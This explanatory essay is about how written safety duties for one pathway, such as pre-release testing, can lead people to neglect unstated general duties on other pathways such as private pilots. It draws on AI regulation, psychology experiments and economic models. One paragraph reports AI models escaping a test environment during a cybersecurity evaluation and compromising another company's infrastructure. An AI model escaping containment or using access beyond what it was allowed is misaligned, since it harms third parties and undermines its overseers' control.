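# How explicit safety requirements on one pathway weaken unstated duties on others

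## What it means for a stated duty to crowd out an unstated one

Laws and company policies often spell out safety duties for one way of doing something and leave the other ways to a general duty of care. People then sometimes treat the other ways as free of duties, although the general duty still applies. When the written rule causes this neglect, the stated duty has crowded out an unstated one. This phrase is a description rather than an established term, as the pattern has no settled name or single literature. The limited evidence comes from research on how doctors respond to payment, legal interpretation, economic models, and the texts of privacy laws, AI laws and company policies.

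Suppose a company makes an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Its safety policy begins by requiring staff to take reasonable care that no product harms the people who use it. The policy also requires safety testing "before public release", but doesn't mention private pilots. A team lends a new version to two clinics for six weeks under a private agreement, without testing it. When a colleague objects, the team leader replies, correctly, that the testing clause doesn't apply because lending the assistant to two clinics is not a public release.

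The public release and the private pilot are *pathways*, routes by which the company may lawfully offer the assistant to patients. A *trigger* is the fact that puts an actor on a pathway and makes that pathway's stated duties apply. In this policy, the trigger is releasing the assistant to the public. The testing clause is an *explicit duty*, a requirement written out for one pathway. The opening sentence is a *general duty*, because it applies on every pathway whether or not the rules for that pathway repeat it. It creates an *implicit duty* for the company to do something to keep the clinics' patients safe during the pilot. Implicit duties that follow instead from a rule's purpose or a trade's shared norms are easier to dispute.

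The implicit duty is less specific than a requirement to test. The team might have met it without a test, for example by having a pharmacist read each answer before a patient saw it, so the missing test does not settle whether the team neglected its duty. The team leader made the narrower mistake of assuming that because the testing clause does not cover pilots, nothing does.

Real rules have the same structure on a much larger scale. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that uses personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent or the organisation's own legitimate interests. Each basis is a pathway with its own conditions, while principles such as fairness apply to all of them. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in 2026, when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* covered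 that summer's changes to EU law.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches most of its duties to the high-risk ones. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, some of which depend on how much computation went into training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect in July 2026. It moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

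AI companies also publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities that would make them strengthen their safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

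### Four situations that look alike

An outsider who sees only an untested pilot cannot tell what kind of case it is. Small changes to the rulebook produce four different ones:

1. Exemption by design. The policy's authors thought about pilots and chose to free them from testing, perhaps because pilots are small and clinicians watch them closely.
2. A neglected general duty. The opening sentence binds the team during pilots too, and the team does nothing to meet it.
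3. A gap. The policy has no opening sentence and no law fills its place. Patients face the same wrong answers, and nobody has a duty to prevent them.
4. Pre-emption. A national law lists everything a regulator may demand of a pilot, leaves testing off the list and forbids regulators to add it.

Only the neglected general duty can be crowding out in the strict sense, because it is the only case where the team still owes something that the written rule could have displaced. The other three cases may be bad policy, but it is up to whoever writes the rules to fix them, since the team hasn't ignored any obligation.

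Deliberate exemptions are common and often sensible. The 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators deliberately limited the ban on providers to putting such a system on the market or into service, leaving them free to develop the technical capability to generate images. The same amendments took AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the text, the European Commission must write the corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead, and those requirements should apply by August 2028. The duty therefore moves to other legislation, though someone who reads only the AI Act could mistake the change for an exemption.

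Even a real exemption usually covers less than people assume, so calling a system "exempt" is incomplete without saying which requirements it is exempt from. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider whose system falls in a high-risk area but poses no significant risk may treat it as not high-risk. The provider must still document that assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

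A duty on the unlisted pathway can be neglected only if a general duty exists there. In the United States, one often does. Willems (2026), in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, lists consumer-protection law, criminal law and negligence claims among the rules that already bind AI companies, and quotes the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Willems adds that a claimant must still prove each legal element and that the company may have defences. A general duty is real but doesn't spell out what it requires in each case, which is part of why a team under deadline can overlook it more easily than a testing clause.

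Gaps are hard to identify because a pathway can have a gap for one duty and none for another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the events to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. If those assessments are right, there is a gap in the duty to report. That would not show a gap in the duty to take reasonable care while running the test, so calling the whole episode "unregulated" conflates the two duties.

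Pre-emption needs an express decision, and legislators sometimes make one. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office general powers, along with versions of some of those powers that carry specific conditions. The European Union's legislators explained that the Office may not avoid those conditions by relying on a related general power, but may still use the general powers they left unspecified. This example concerns an authority's powers rather than a company's duties, but it shows legislators deciding in advance how a specific provision affects the related general one, which most rulebooks leave readers to work out.

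A policy can also leave its author free to do more than it requires. In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to. The clarification means that the policy does not limit when Anthropic may pause, but it creates no duty to pause in cases the policy does not list. A critic who alleges neglect in those cases would have to find the duty in the law or in the policy's stated purpose.

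### Intended and unintended safe harbours

A safe harbour, in the ordinary legal sense, is protection that a rule-maker deliberately grants to those who meet set conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one for outside audits of AI companies. Its model is regimes in which an organisation that finds its own violation through systematic auditing, promptly discloses it and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The AI Act contains another safe harbour, for high-risk systems that meet the essential cybersecurity requirements of a separate EU law on digital products. These systems count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too, to the extent that the maker's formal declaration under the other law covers those requirements.

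An *unintended safe harbour* is a pathway that people treat as exempt from a duty although the rule-maker did not intend the exemption. The clinic pilot becomes one if the team leader's interpretation spreads through the company. Because nobody set conditions for entering this safe harbour, it has no fixed limits. A six-week pilot at two clinics can grow into a year-long programme at two hundred while the contract still calls it a pilot.

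It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rule-maker meant to grant protection. Conditions, exclusions and a stated reason are good signs of intent, but an omission alone is weak evidence. The answer is less clear when a rule-maker learns that people are relying on an omission for protection and leaves it alone for years. At some point the tolerance starts to look intentional, and it would be unfair to accuse those who relied on it of evasion.

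### What would show crowding out

A stated duty crowds out an unstated one when introducing an explicit rule causes care on the unlisted pathway to fall below what it would otherwise have been. If a survey found that only three in ten of the company's pilots get any safety check, that low rate alone would not be evidence of crowding out, because pilots may never have had checks.

Crowding out is measured against what would have happened without the stated duty. Suppose the share of pilots with a check had been rising by five points a year, then stayed at 30% for two years after the testing clause took effect. The shortfall is ten points, even though the share never fell. If the share instead dropped from 40% to 30%, but dropped just as far at similar companies with no testing clause, the cause is probably something else, such as tighter budgets.

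In April 2004 the UK began paying general practices for their results on more than 150 indicators of good care. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, made up 20 to 25% of practice income. Doctors still owed their patients proper care in everything the indicators left out. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed how recorded care changed relative to earlier trends. For 19 indicators that never carried a payment, the median change after one year was zero. After three years the median was 1.9 percentage points below trend, and the middle half of the indicators ranged from 5.5 points below to 0.1 above. Most of the decline was in simple tasks that fit into any consultation, which were 4.3 points below trend, while the treatment indicators hardly changed.

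Ho and colleagues rightly call this only potential "crowding out". All 19 indicators come from a single earlier study, and the estimate assumes that care would have kept improving at its old pace, which becomes doubtful as performance nears its maximum. The evidence also concerns payments rather than duties, so it applies to safety rules only by analogy. Some studies in the review found the opposite pattern, "halo effects", in which paying for an activity in one group of patients was associated with more of it in groups outside the scheme. A testing clause might similarly increase testing in pilots by giving a team the tools and the habit.

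A comparison group is a better baseline than an old trend. When Scotland dropped the payments in 2016 and England kept them, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, used the English practices to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without the change. They studied the removal of incentives, but the design would work equally well for a testing clause. Researchers could follow the pilots in two similar groups of companies, only one of which adopts the clause.

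Economists can make the comparison exactly in a model by solving the same game with and without the rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) does this for a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt its product. In its model, a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule, because the developer invests less in safety. This meets the test for a fall in care, but it is not crowding out in the strict sense. The developer in the model has no safety duty to neglect, so the rule worsens an existing gap.

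Crowding out is also hard to measure, because an explicit duty tends to produce paperwork on its own pathway and none elsewhere. The company will have a test report for every release and perhaps no records for its pilots, even those it ran carefully. Ho and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since it is hard to tell whether doctors are giving better care or just keeping better records of the care they already gave. Anyone who compares pathways by counting documents will tend to find neglect on the unlisted one, whether or not it exists.

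### How a written rule could lower care elsewhere

Stating duties on one pathway could weaken unstated duties on others in four ways. First, readers may take the list of duties as complete and infer that whatever it omits carries none. Lawyers call this negative implication *expressio unius*, and it depends on a closure principle, an assumption about cases the rules do not mention. Second, people with limited time may spend it on the duties that someone has written down and will check. Third, people may treat a stated minimum as sufficient care, so staff who have met it, or who see that it does not apply to them, stop asking what else the situation requires. Fourth, actors may arrange their work so that it falls on the pathway with the fewest stated duties.

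The company's choice of pathway complicates the test, because total care can fall even when care on each pathway stays the same. Suppose the company tests every release and checks three in ten pilots, both before and after the testing clause, but after the clause it starts labelling half of its releases as pilots. More patients would then use an unchecked assistant, but a survey of pilots would still find that three in ten were checked.

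## Why readers take silence as an exemption

The team leader in the clinic example read a clause about public releases and concluded that pilots carry no safety duties at all. That conclusion is wrong, but the reasoning behind it is ordinary and often sound. A hotel guest who reads that the room rate covers breakfast and parking will assume that dinner costs extra, because the hotel would have had every reason to mention a free dinner. Applied to the company's safety policy, the same reasoning runs like this:

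1. The policy's authors knew which safety duties staff have.
2. They wrote the policy to tell staff about the duties that matter.
3. If pilots carried a safety duty, the authors would therefore have listed it.
4. The policy lists no duty for pilots, so pilots probably carry none.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why listeners reason this way in conversation. They expect a cooperative speaker to follow the maxim "Make your contribution as informative as is required", so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. *When Lawyers Are More Logical Than Ordinary Speakers* (Domaneschi, Poggi and Marocchini, 2022) gives negative implication as a common example of a legal rule of interpretation that amounts to Grice's maxim.

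Authors leave duties out for other reasons too. They may never have thought about pilots, may have found the duty too obvious to mention, or may have disagreed about it and dropped the subject. In the clinic case, they had already covered pilots in the policy's opening sentence and saw no need to repeat themselves. Silence is stronger evidence of an exemption when these other explanations are unlikely.

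### How much silence should count

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, half impose a safety duty on pilots. Of those 50, 45 list the duty in their policies, and the other 50 companies never list it. The duty is then missing from 55 policies, but only 5 of those 55 companies impose it, so a reader who finds nothing about pilots should put the chance of a duty at about 9%. If only 15 of the 50 companies with the duty list it, it is missing from 85 policies. Of those 85 companies, 35 impose it, so the chance is about 41%.

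The general formula needs two quantities. Let p be the reader's belief, before seeing the list, that the duty exists. Let c be the chance that the authors would have listed the duty if it did exist. After silence, the belief becomes:

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The exemption therefore depends on how complete the list seems. A page of rough notes suggests a low c, while forty detailed clauses suggest that the writers thought of everything. A written rule can thus weaken a duty it does not mention. If a company replaces the notes with the forty clauses, a reader who started out 50% confident that the duty applies might end up at 9% instead of 41%, although nothing about pilots has changed.

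A reader who already knows of a general duty is in a better position:

| Belief before reading the list | After silence, if the list seems patchy (c = 0.3) | After silence, if the list seems complete (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% |

A colleague who remembers the policy's opening sentence might start out 95% confident that the duty applies. Even a list that seems complete would leave her at 66%. A c of 0.9 is also too high for her, because authors who have already stated a general duty have little reason to repeat it for every pathway. With a lower c, she should end up nearer 93%, so silence should barely change her confidence. The inference misleads readers most when they have forgotten the general duty or never saw it.

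How strongly silence suggests an exemption depends on the duty. If a rule requires testing "before public release", its authors were thinking about when to require testing, and they could have covered pilots by deleting the word "public". A team leader running a pilot may reasonably conclude that they chose not to require testing there. But the phrase is poor evidence about whether someone must keep patients safe during the pilot, since the authors were not listing the ways to do that.

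### What people infer from a short list of rules

The formula describes a careful reader. Psychologists and philosophers have studied what people actually do by using made-up rules that nobody has an opinion about beforehand.

*Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) tested two closure principles. Under the liberty principle, people may do anything the rules do not forbid. Under residual prohibition, they may do only what the rules expressly allow. Nichols and Gaus predicted that learners would choose between the two by assuming that the teacher had picked helpful examples. A teacher who wants to convey that pupils may do almost anything will save time by naming the exceptions, so a list of prohibitions suggests the liberty principle, while a list of permissions suggests residual prohibition.

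The results matched the prediction. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023), which later reused the method, describes one of the experiments. American adults read about a fictional set of "rules of mice" with only two rules. People inferred that mice may not enter the green barn when the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, but that mice may enter it when the rules banned them from the other two. Nichols and Gaus also found a bias towards liberty, in that people who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that an unmentioned action was permissible.

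This tendency weakened when the unmentioned action could cause harm, so a team that can picture a patient taking the wrong dose has a reason to doubt that silence means permission. But the team can doubt that an action is permissible without believing it has any particular duty. It must also notice the possible harm, which is harder when a pilot is small and nothing has gone wrong yet.

Safety policies mostly tell people what they must do, not what they may or may not do, so Stegall and colleagues added a list of obligations. They gave each kind of list to 40 adults, then asked about a mouse called Marky who wants to visit the green barn. Participants rated how permissible, obligatory and forbidden the visit would be, on scales from 1 to 6.

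| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Permissible | Obligatory | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 2.36 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 1.32 | 2.68 |

After reading that mice must visit two barns, adults gave a visit to the third an average rating of only 1.32 for "obligatory". They agreed much less on whether Marky may go there. The average rating for "permissible" was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although the rating for "forbidden" was reliably below it. On the whole, adults treated the listed duties as the only duties and leaned towards treating anything else as optional. They did not infer a new obligation from any of the three lists.

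Stegall and colleagues also tried a simpler version on 103 children aged four to six. Of the 33 children who heard that mice "have to" go into two barns, only 7 said that Marky had to go into the third, a result similar to the adults'. But 23 of the 33 said it was not okay for Marky to go there, whereas adults leaned towards allowing it. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce norms strictly and tend to confuse what someone ought to do with what someone can do. They add that American adults may lean towards liberty because their culture prizes individual choice, and that adults in cultures with tighter norms might answer more like the children. If so, readers bring their own closure principle to a rulebook, and a company with offices in several countries can't assume that all its staff bring the same one.

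These experiments show that people draw the inference, but they do not show anyone losing a duty. No group began with a general duty, such as a rule that mice must keep each other safe, so participants had no reason to think a visit to the green barn was obligatory, and the listed rules had no duty to displace. The adults also read that the rulebook had "only two rules", which puts c close to 1 in the formula, while readers of a real policy have to guess how complete it is. To test crowding out directly, researchers would give every participant the general safety rule and give half of them a specific rule as well, for example that mice must check the red barn for traps. They would then ask everyone what mice owe each other in the green barn.

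People do recognise some unstated duties. Stegall and colleagues cite earlier work in which young children judged that people are obliged to help even strangers. The researchers don't settle how people come to recognise such duties, but suggest that a learner might generalise broadly from a few cases or might want to see themselves as a good person.

### Negative implication as a rule of law

Courts use the same inference when they interpret statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a law that names specific grounds for liability. Negative implication suggests that nobody is liable under that law on any other ground. Some American courts also presume that Congress acted on purpose when it used certain words in one section of an act and omitted them from another. The team leader could similarly argue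 that the policy's writers knew how to require testing, since they required it before public releases, and that they chose not to require it for pilots.

The inference that silence means exemption is only a presumption, which the rest of the text or its context can defeat. In *Pragmatic Maxims and Presumptions in Legal Interpretation*, Macagno, Walton and Sartor analyse both Grice's maxims and the arguments of legal interpretation as presumptions of this kind.

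In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to infer that a law naming one danger ruled out considering another. The Americans with Disabilities Act let employers turn away applicants who posed a direct threat to other people in the workplace. A federal agency's regulation also let employers turn away people whose disabilities endangered only themselves. An appeals court had held that Congress ruled out this extension by mentioning threats to others.

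*Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* (Chen, 2025) recounts the Supreme Court's three objections to the appeals court's argument. The act set out what an employer's standards "may include", which signals an open list. Lawmakers and agencies had no habit of mentioning threats to others and threats to oneself as a pair, so omitting one was not conspicuous. The argument also had no stopping point, because it would equally prevent an employer from rejecting someone who endangered people outside the workplace. In the formula, an open list and an unfamiliar pairing both mean a low c. Congress could easily have accepted the agency's extension without mentioning it.

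Scholars have attacked negative implication as a general rule because every sentence mentions some things and leaves out others. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), think it applies too broadly to reflect how people use language. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who finds the rule helpful when Congress has plausibly considered all the alternatives. Drafters do sometimes leave things out deliberately. Tobia and colleagues mention a survey in which most of the congressional staff questioned knew and accepted the idea behind negative implication, although they did not know its Latin name.

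Lawmakers may also not be cooperative speakers in Grice's sense. Chen cites the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who argues that legislation is often strategic speech and so carries different commitments from ordinary conversation. A statute may be silent because lawmakers failed to agree, in which case the silence is weak evidence of whether a duty exists. Company policies are probably closer to ordinary conversation, because their writers usually want staff to understand them, so inferring an exemption from silence is more reasonable for a company policy than for a hard-fought statute.

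Even where negative implication applies, it determines only what the listed provision requires. A court could agree that a statute imposes no duty to test pilot programs and still hold a company liable for negligence if it ran one carelessly.

### When readers can see what a rule is for

People seem less willing to treat silence as an exemption when a rule has an obvious purpose. Most rules in laws and company policies have one, unlike rules about mice and barns.

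Tobia and colleagues asked 4,500 people in the United States about short rules. One rule was "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats", and a man then walks in with a pet rabbit. When the rule was part of a law, 52% thought it banned only dogs and cats, as negative implication predicts. When it was a restaurant chain's own rule, only 36% thought so. The majority extended the chain's rule to something it did not list, presumably because they could guess why a restaurant would keep dogs and cats out.

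Tobia and colleagues conclude that negative implication lacks support among ordinary readers. Their evidence on this point is thinner than the number of participants suggests, because the statistical tests used only the question each person saw first, which left a few dozen answers for each version of each question. The result for the restaurant chain (p = 0.02) also misses the strict threshold they set to account for their many comparisons. Still, under the liberty principle, a clear majority should have favoured admitting the rabbit, and neither version produced one.

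Chen asked whether pointing out the inference changes people's minds. About 1,500 people, sampled to resemble the US adult population, read that an animal-feed label must state the feed's ingredients. They then judged whether the label must also give the percentage of each ingredient. About half read the wording in a law, and the rest read it in a manufacturer's instructions to a graphic designer.

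Some participants received no guidance, and others received an instruction to give the words their ordinary meaning. A third group received the same instruction and a plain-language reminder of negative implication. It explained that mentioning some things usually implies excluding the rest, and gave the example of a sign that permits pets in a park on weekdays. It also warned that the inference depends on context. Chen's results imply these shares of people who thought that the label must give percentages:

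| Guidance | Wording from a law | Wording from instructions to a designer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Ordinary meaning | 52% | 59% |
| Ordinary meaning and the reminder | 56% | 44% |

In the law version, the reminder cut agreement by 9 percentage points compared with no guidance. Agreement was 4 points higher with the reminder than with the ordinary-meaning instruction, but chance could explain that difference. (The article's summary paragraph mistakenly reports the second comparison as the significant one.) In the designer version, the reminder cut agreement by 12 points compared with no guidance and by 15 points compared with the ordinary-meaning instruction.

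Without guidance, almost two-thirds of people thought the law required something it did not mention, and more than half still thought so after the reminder. These readers were adding a duty to the list. They may have been thinking about what a buyer of animal feed would want to know, whereas it is unclear why a mouse would have to visit a barn.

In a company, a colleague's remark can have the same effect as Chen's reminder, as when the team leader says that the testing clause covers only public releases. If the effect carries over, such a remark would change the mind of roughly one listener in ten. That effect is modest and comes from a single scenario. Chen also cannot tell why the reminder worked. It may have made people stop and think, in which case a reminder of the general duty might work just as well in the opposite direction. As in the mouse experiments, participants did not begin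 with a general duty, so the study does not measure how easily a remark about silence can displace one.

### Lawyers and compliance staff

Companies often leave the interpretation of their duties to lawyers and compliance staff, who might reason differently from the public. Legal training could teach people to stick to the literal text. It could also teach them an established maxim, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* ("to express one thing is to exclude others"), that supports treating silence as an exemption, which other readers do only hesitantly.

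Domaneschi and colleagues compared 137 Italian law graduates, 90 of whom described themselves as attorneys, with 106 graduates in other subjects. Participants rated readings of 24 sentences, half from statutes and half from everyday speech. Each reading was either literal or included something the sentence only implied. The law graduates accepted implied readings of statutes about as readily as the other graduates did, with average ratings of 3.94 and 4.06 out of 6. They were more reluctant only with everyday speech (3.73 against 4.08), which surprised the researchers.

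Domaneschi and colleagues give the example of a law that punishes "anyone who uses a firearm in a violent crime". The implied reading is that the person must use the firearm to commit the crime. This example bears only indirectly on silence, because filling in an obvious detail is different from concluding that an unlisted duty does not exist.

Tobia and colleagues recruited law students who had not yet taken a course on legislation, and 122 of them judged the case of the pet rabbit. Their answers bear more directly on the question, but the article is inconsistent about them. According to the main text, the students accepted negative implication, but a summary table marks the result as unclear.

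Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, ran a much larger study using real disputes. In each of 180 cases, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text by relying on one rule of interpretation over another. Martínez showed the disputed wording to 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. This suggests that judges and ordinary readers mostly share instincts about language. However, the figures combine many rules of interpretation, so they do not measure how lawyers handle negative implication.

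Experience of real disputes may also change the effect. Chen points out that lawyers have more time than survey participants and might think of the narrower reading without a reminder. They can also look for further evidence, and evidence for the narrower reading could shift their opinion more than a reminder shifts a layperson's.

Neither Chen, Tobia and colleagues nor Domaneschi and colleagues report separate results for compliance staff. Unlike survey participants, these staff can sometimes ask whoever wrote a policy what an omission means instead of guessing c. They may also know the general duty well and so begin with a high p. But someone who works from a checklist extracted from the policy may never see the opening sentence. The list then looks complete, because nothing on it suggests a wider duty.

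### Whether "including" keeps a list open

Drafters often try to block the inference with "including" or "including but not limited to". American lawyers presume that "include" introduces an open list, but ordinary readers do not reliably read it that way. Tobia and colleagues asked about a law under which the term "motor vehicle" shall include automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons and motor cycles. Participants who saw this wording presented as a law leaned towards reading the list as complete, though results across all versions of the question were mixed. The law students in the study were divided. A drafter who relies on "include" alone may therefore satisfy a court and still mislead the staff who have to follow the rule.

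Courts do not always treat the words "may include" as decisive. The phrase helped to defeat negative implication in *Echazabal* but left room for argument in Kentucky, where the constitution provides that the procedure for appointing minor officials "may include a requirement of consent by the Senate". A state law also required the consent of the House of Representatives, which raised the question of whether naming the Senate had excluded the House. The Kentucky Supreme Court acknowledged that the phrase seemed straightforward at first, but, as Chen explains, the history of the clause made the answer less obvious.

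"Including but not limited to" should work better than "including" because it makes it explicit that the list is incomplete. Tobia and colleagues' question about "include" does not test that prediction. Even a reader who understands the longer phrase learns only that there may be other items, not what they are.

The phrase "including but not limited to" extends only the list it is attached to. Suppose a company's policy required "safeguards, including but not limited to testing, before public release". Staff would know that a public release might need more than testing, but the clause would not cover a private pilot. To remind staff of their general duty in that case, the company would need different wording, such as a savings clause stating that they must take reasonable care during pilots too.

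## How effort shifts toward duties that are written down and checked

A team can know it owes care to the clinics' patients during a pilot and still take less care once the company adopts a clause requiring release tests. Someone will ask whether the team ran the tests, but probably nobody will ask about the pilot. If the same three engineers do both jobs, the hours they spend on the tests may come out of their time for the pilot.

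*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains how pay affects the way workers divide their time. An employer can measure only some of what a worker does, and rewarding that part draws time away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get less of whatever the tests do not capture, such as curiosity. A safety duty affects people's time in the same way if someone checks it and neglecting it has consequences.

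### A model with two tasks

Let t1 be the team's effort on testing public releases and t2 its effort on keeping pilots safe. In a simple version of the model, the team chooses both to maximise

(1 + b)t1 + t2 − (t1² + t2²)/2 − g·t1·t2

Even without checks, a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the team, because its members care about patients or fear a lawsuit. Checking adds a reward b for release tests, including any penalty the team avoids by running them. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last.

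The final term links the two tasks. If g is positive, work on one makes the other harder, as when both need the same engineers. If g is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when test questions written for releases can also be used for pilots.

The team stops adding effort to a task when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives two conditions:

t1 + g·t2 = 1 + b

t2 + g·t1 = 1

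Solving them gives the effort on each task, as long as g lies between −1 and 1 and neither answer is negative:

t1 = (1 + b − g)/(1 − g²)

t2 = (1 − g(1 + b))/(1 − g²)

| How the tasks are linked | Reward for release tests (b) | Effort on releases (t1) | Effort on pilots (t2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| No link (g = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
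| No link (g = 0) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, checking doubles the effort on releases and halves the effort on pilots. If b rises to 1, effort on pilots falls to zero, even if everyone on the team understands the policy and values the clinics' patients as much as before.

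When the tasks help each other, the same reward raises effort on both. Whether explicit duties crowd out unstated ones therefore depends on the sign of g, which is a fact about the work and cannot be derived from the algebra. The sign may also change over time. For example, writing the first set of test questions takes engineers away from pilots, but a year later those questions may save each pilot team a week.

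Checks on releases can also be worthwhile even when they crowd out effort on pilots. In the competing case, total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, and pilots lose half a unit of effort for every unit that releases gain. The checks do more harm than good only if a unit of effort protects patients more than twice as well in a pilot as in a release. That could be true of a very early version whose errors nobody has had a chance to find, but a critic would have to argue for it.

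Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when tasks compete for a person's time, the case for rewarding one weakens as the other becomes harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They also considered giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. If one engineer tests releases and another looks after pilots, the two tasks no longer compete for the same person's time.

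In the model, only the reward, b, affects how the team divides its effort. A testing clause that nobody enforces has a b close to zero, so it would not change how the team spends its hours, but it could still lead readers to infer that the pathways it doesn't mention are exempt.

### Air rules and pollution of water and land

Factories face a physical version of the two-task problem. A filter that keeps particles out of the air leaves sludge that the plant must dispose of. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on plants in counties that fail national air-quality standards, so researchers can compare those plants with similar ones in cleaner counties, using the releases to air, water and land that plants report to a federal register.

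Studies differ on whether stricter air rules shift pollution elsewhere. Michael Greenstone's *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (2003) found little sign that tougher air rules raised iron and steel plants' releases to water or land. Matthew Gibson's *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (2019), which examined rules on airborne particles across a wider range of industries, found that regulated plants released more into water. Firms with a regulated plant also released more into the air from their plants elsewhere, which is closer to a choice of pathway than to a shift of effort within one workplace.

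Both studies may be right, because how easily a plant can move its waste from air to water depends on its equipment. In the model's terms, g could differ between industries. Neither result establishes crowding out in the strict sense, because other laws limit what a plant may put into a river, and a plant that discharges more but stays within its water permit has not neglected a duty.

Pollution control also includes tasks that help each other. The scrubbers that coal power stations install to remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke also remove some of the mercury. A duty that names only sulphur dioxide can therefore reduce mercury too. The "halo effects" among British doctors may have a similar cause, if a surgery can easily extend a check from one group of patients to others.

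### When checking weakens the will to do more

The two-task model treats the team's motives as fixed, but the checks might also change how much the team values taking care when nobody asks for it. Engineers who used to test their work because they worried about patients may come to think of testing as something they do for the compliance department. Economists call this *motivational crowding out*.

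The model can include this effect if m replaces the value of 1 that the team puts on each unit of care. In this example, introducing the checks (b = 0.5) lowers m from 1 to 0.8. If the tasks have no link, effort on pilots falls from 1.00 to 0.80, even though the two jobs do not compete for time. If the tasks help each other, effort on pilots ends up at 1.93 instead of 2.33, slightly below the 2.00 it started from, so the one-fifth drop in m is enough to cancel the benefit of the shared test questions.

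Most of the evidence for motivational crowding out comes from laboratory games about wages. *Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes an early version in which an "employer" offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. A "worker" who accepted could choose any level from 1 to 10. Effort cost the worker money and the wage was guaranteed, so a selfish worker would choose 1. On average, employers asked for 7 and workers gave 4.4, and workers gave more effort when the offer was more generous.

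Fehr and Gächter then let employers add a fine for workers who gave less than the requested effort. Employers had a one-in-three chance of proving a shortfall, and the largest fine was just big enough to make a selfish worker choose an effort level of 4. Workers gave less effort under contracts with fines than under contracts without them, except when the offer was stingy. Employers and workers together earned less, but employers earned more because they stopped offering generous wages and relied on the threat of fines instead, so they had no reason to notice a problem.

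In these games, the fine could enforce only modest effort, and everything above that depended on goodwill. A safety policy has the same limit if it can enforce a test but not the curiosity that makes an engineer look into an odd answer. However, the games have only one task, so they do not show effort moving from a checked duty to an unchecked one.

Enforcement does not always have this effect. Fehr and Gächter also describe a version in which employers could see a worker's effort and then pay to reward or punish it. The share of workers who gave less effort than the employer had asked for fell from 83% to 26%, and 38% gave more. Workers faced consequences in both versions, but here a person responded to what they had done, while the fine was threatened in the contract beforehand. If that difference matters for safety, a reviewer who reads how a team ran its pilot and responds to it might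 damage goodwill less than a fixed penalty would. Fehr and Gächter say that their results are not a general case against explicit incentives.

*Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2005) compared several kinds of contract. An unenforceable promise of a voluntary bonus for good work did better than an explicit incentive, but a generous upfront wage alone did worse. By analogy, a company that deleted its testing clause and relied on a general appeal to conscience might end up with less care on both pathways.

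### After the incentive ends

If checks only compete with other work for people's time, removing them should restore the old balance. In the model, setting b back to zero returns t2 to its starting value. If checks also make people less willing to do unchecked work, that effect could persist after the checks are removed.

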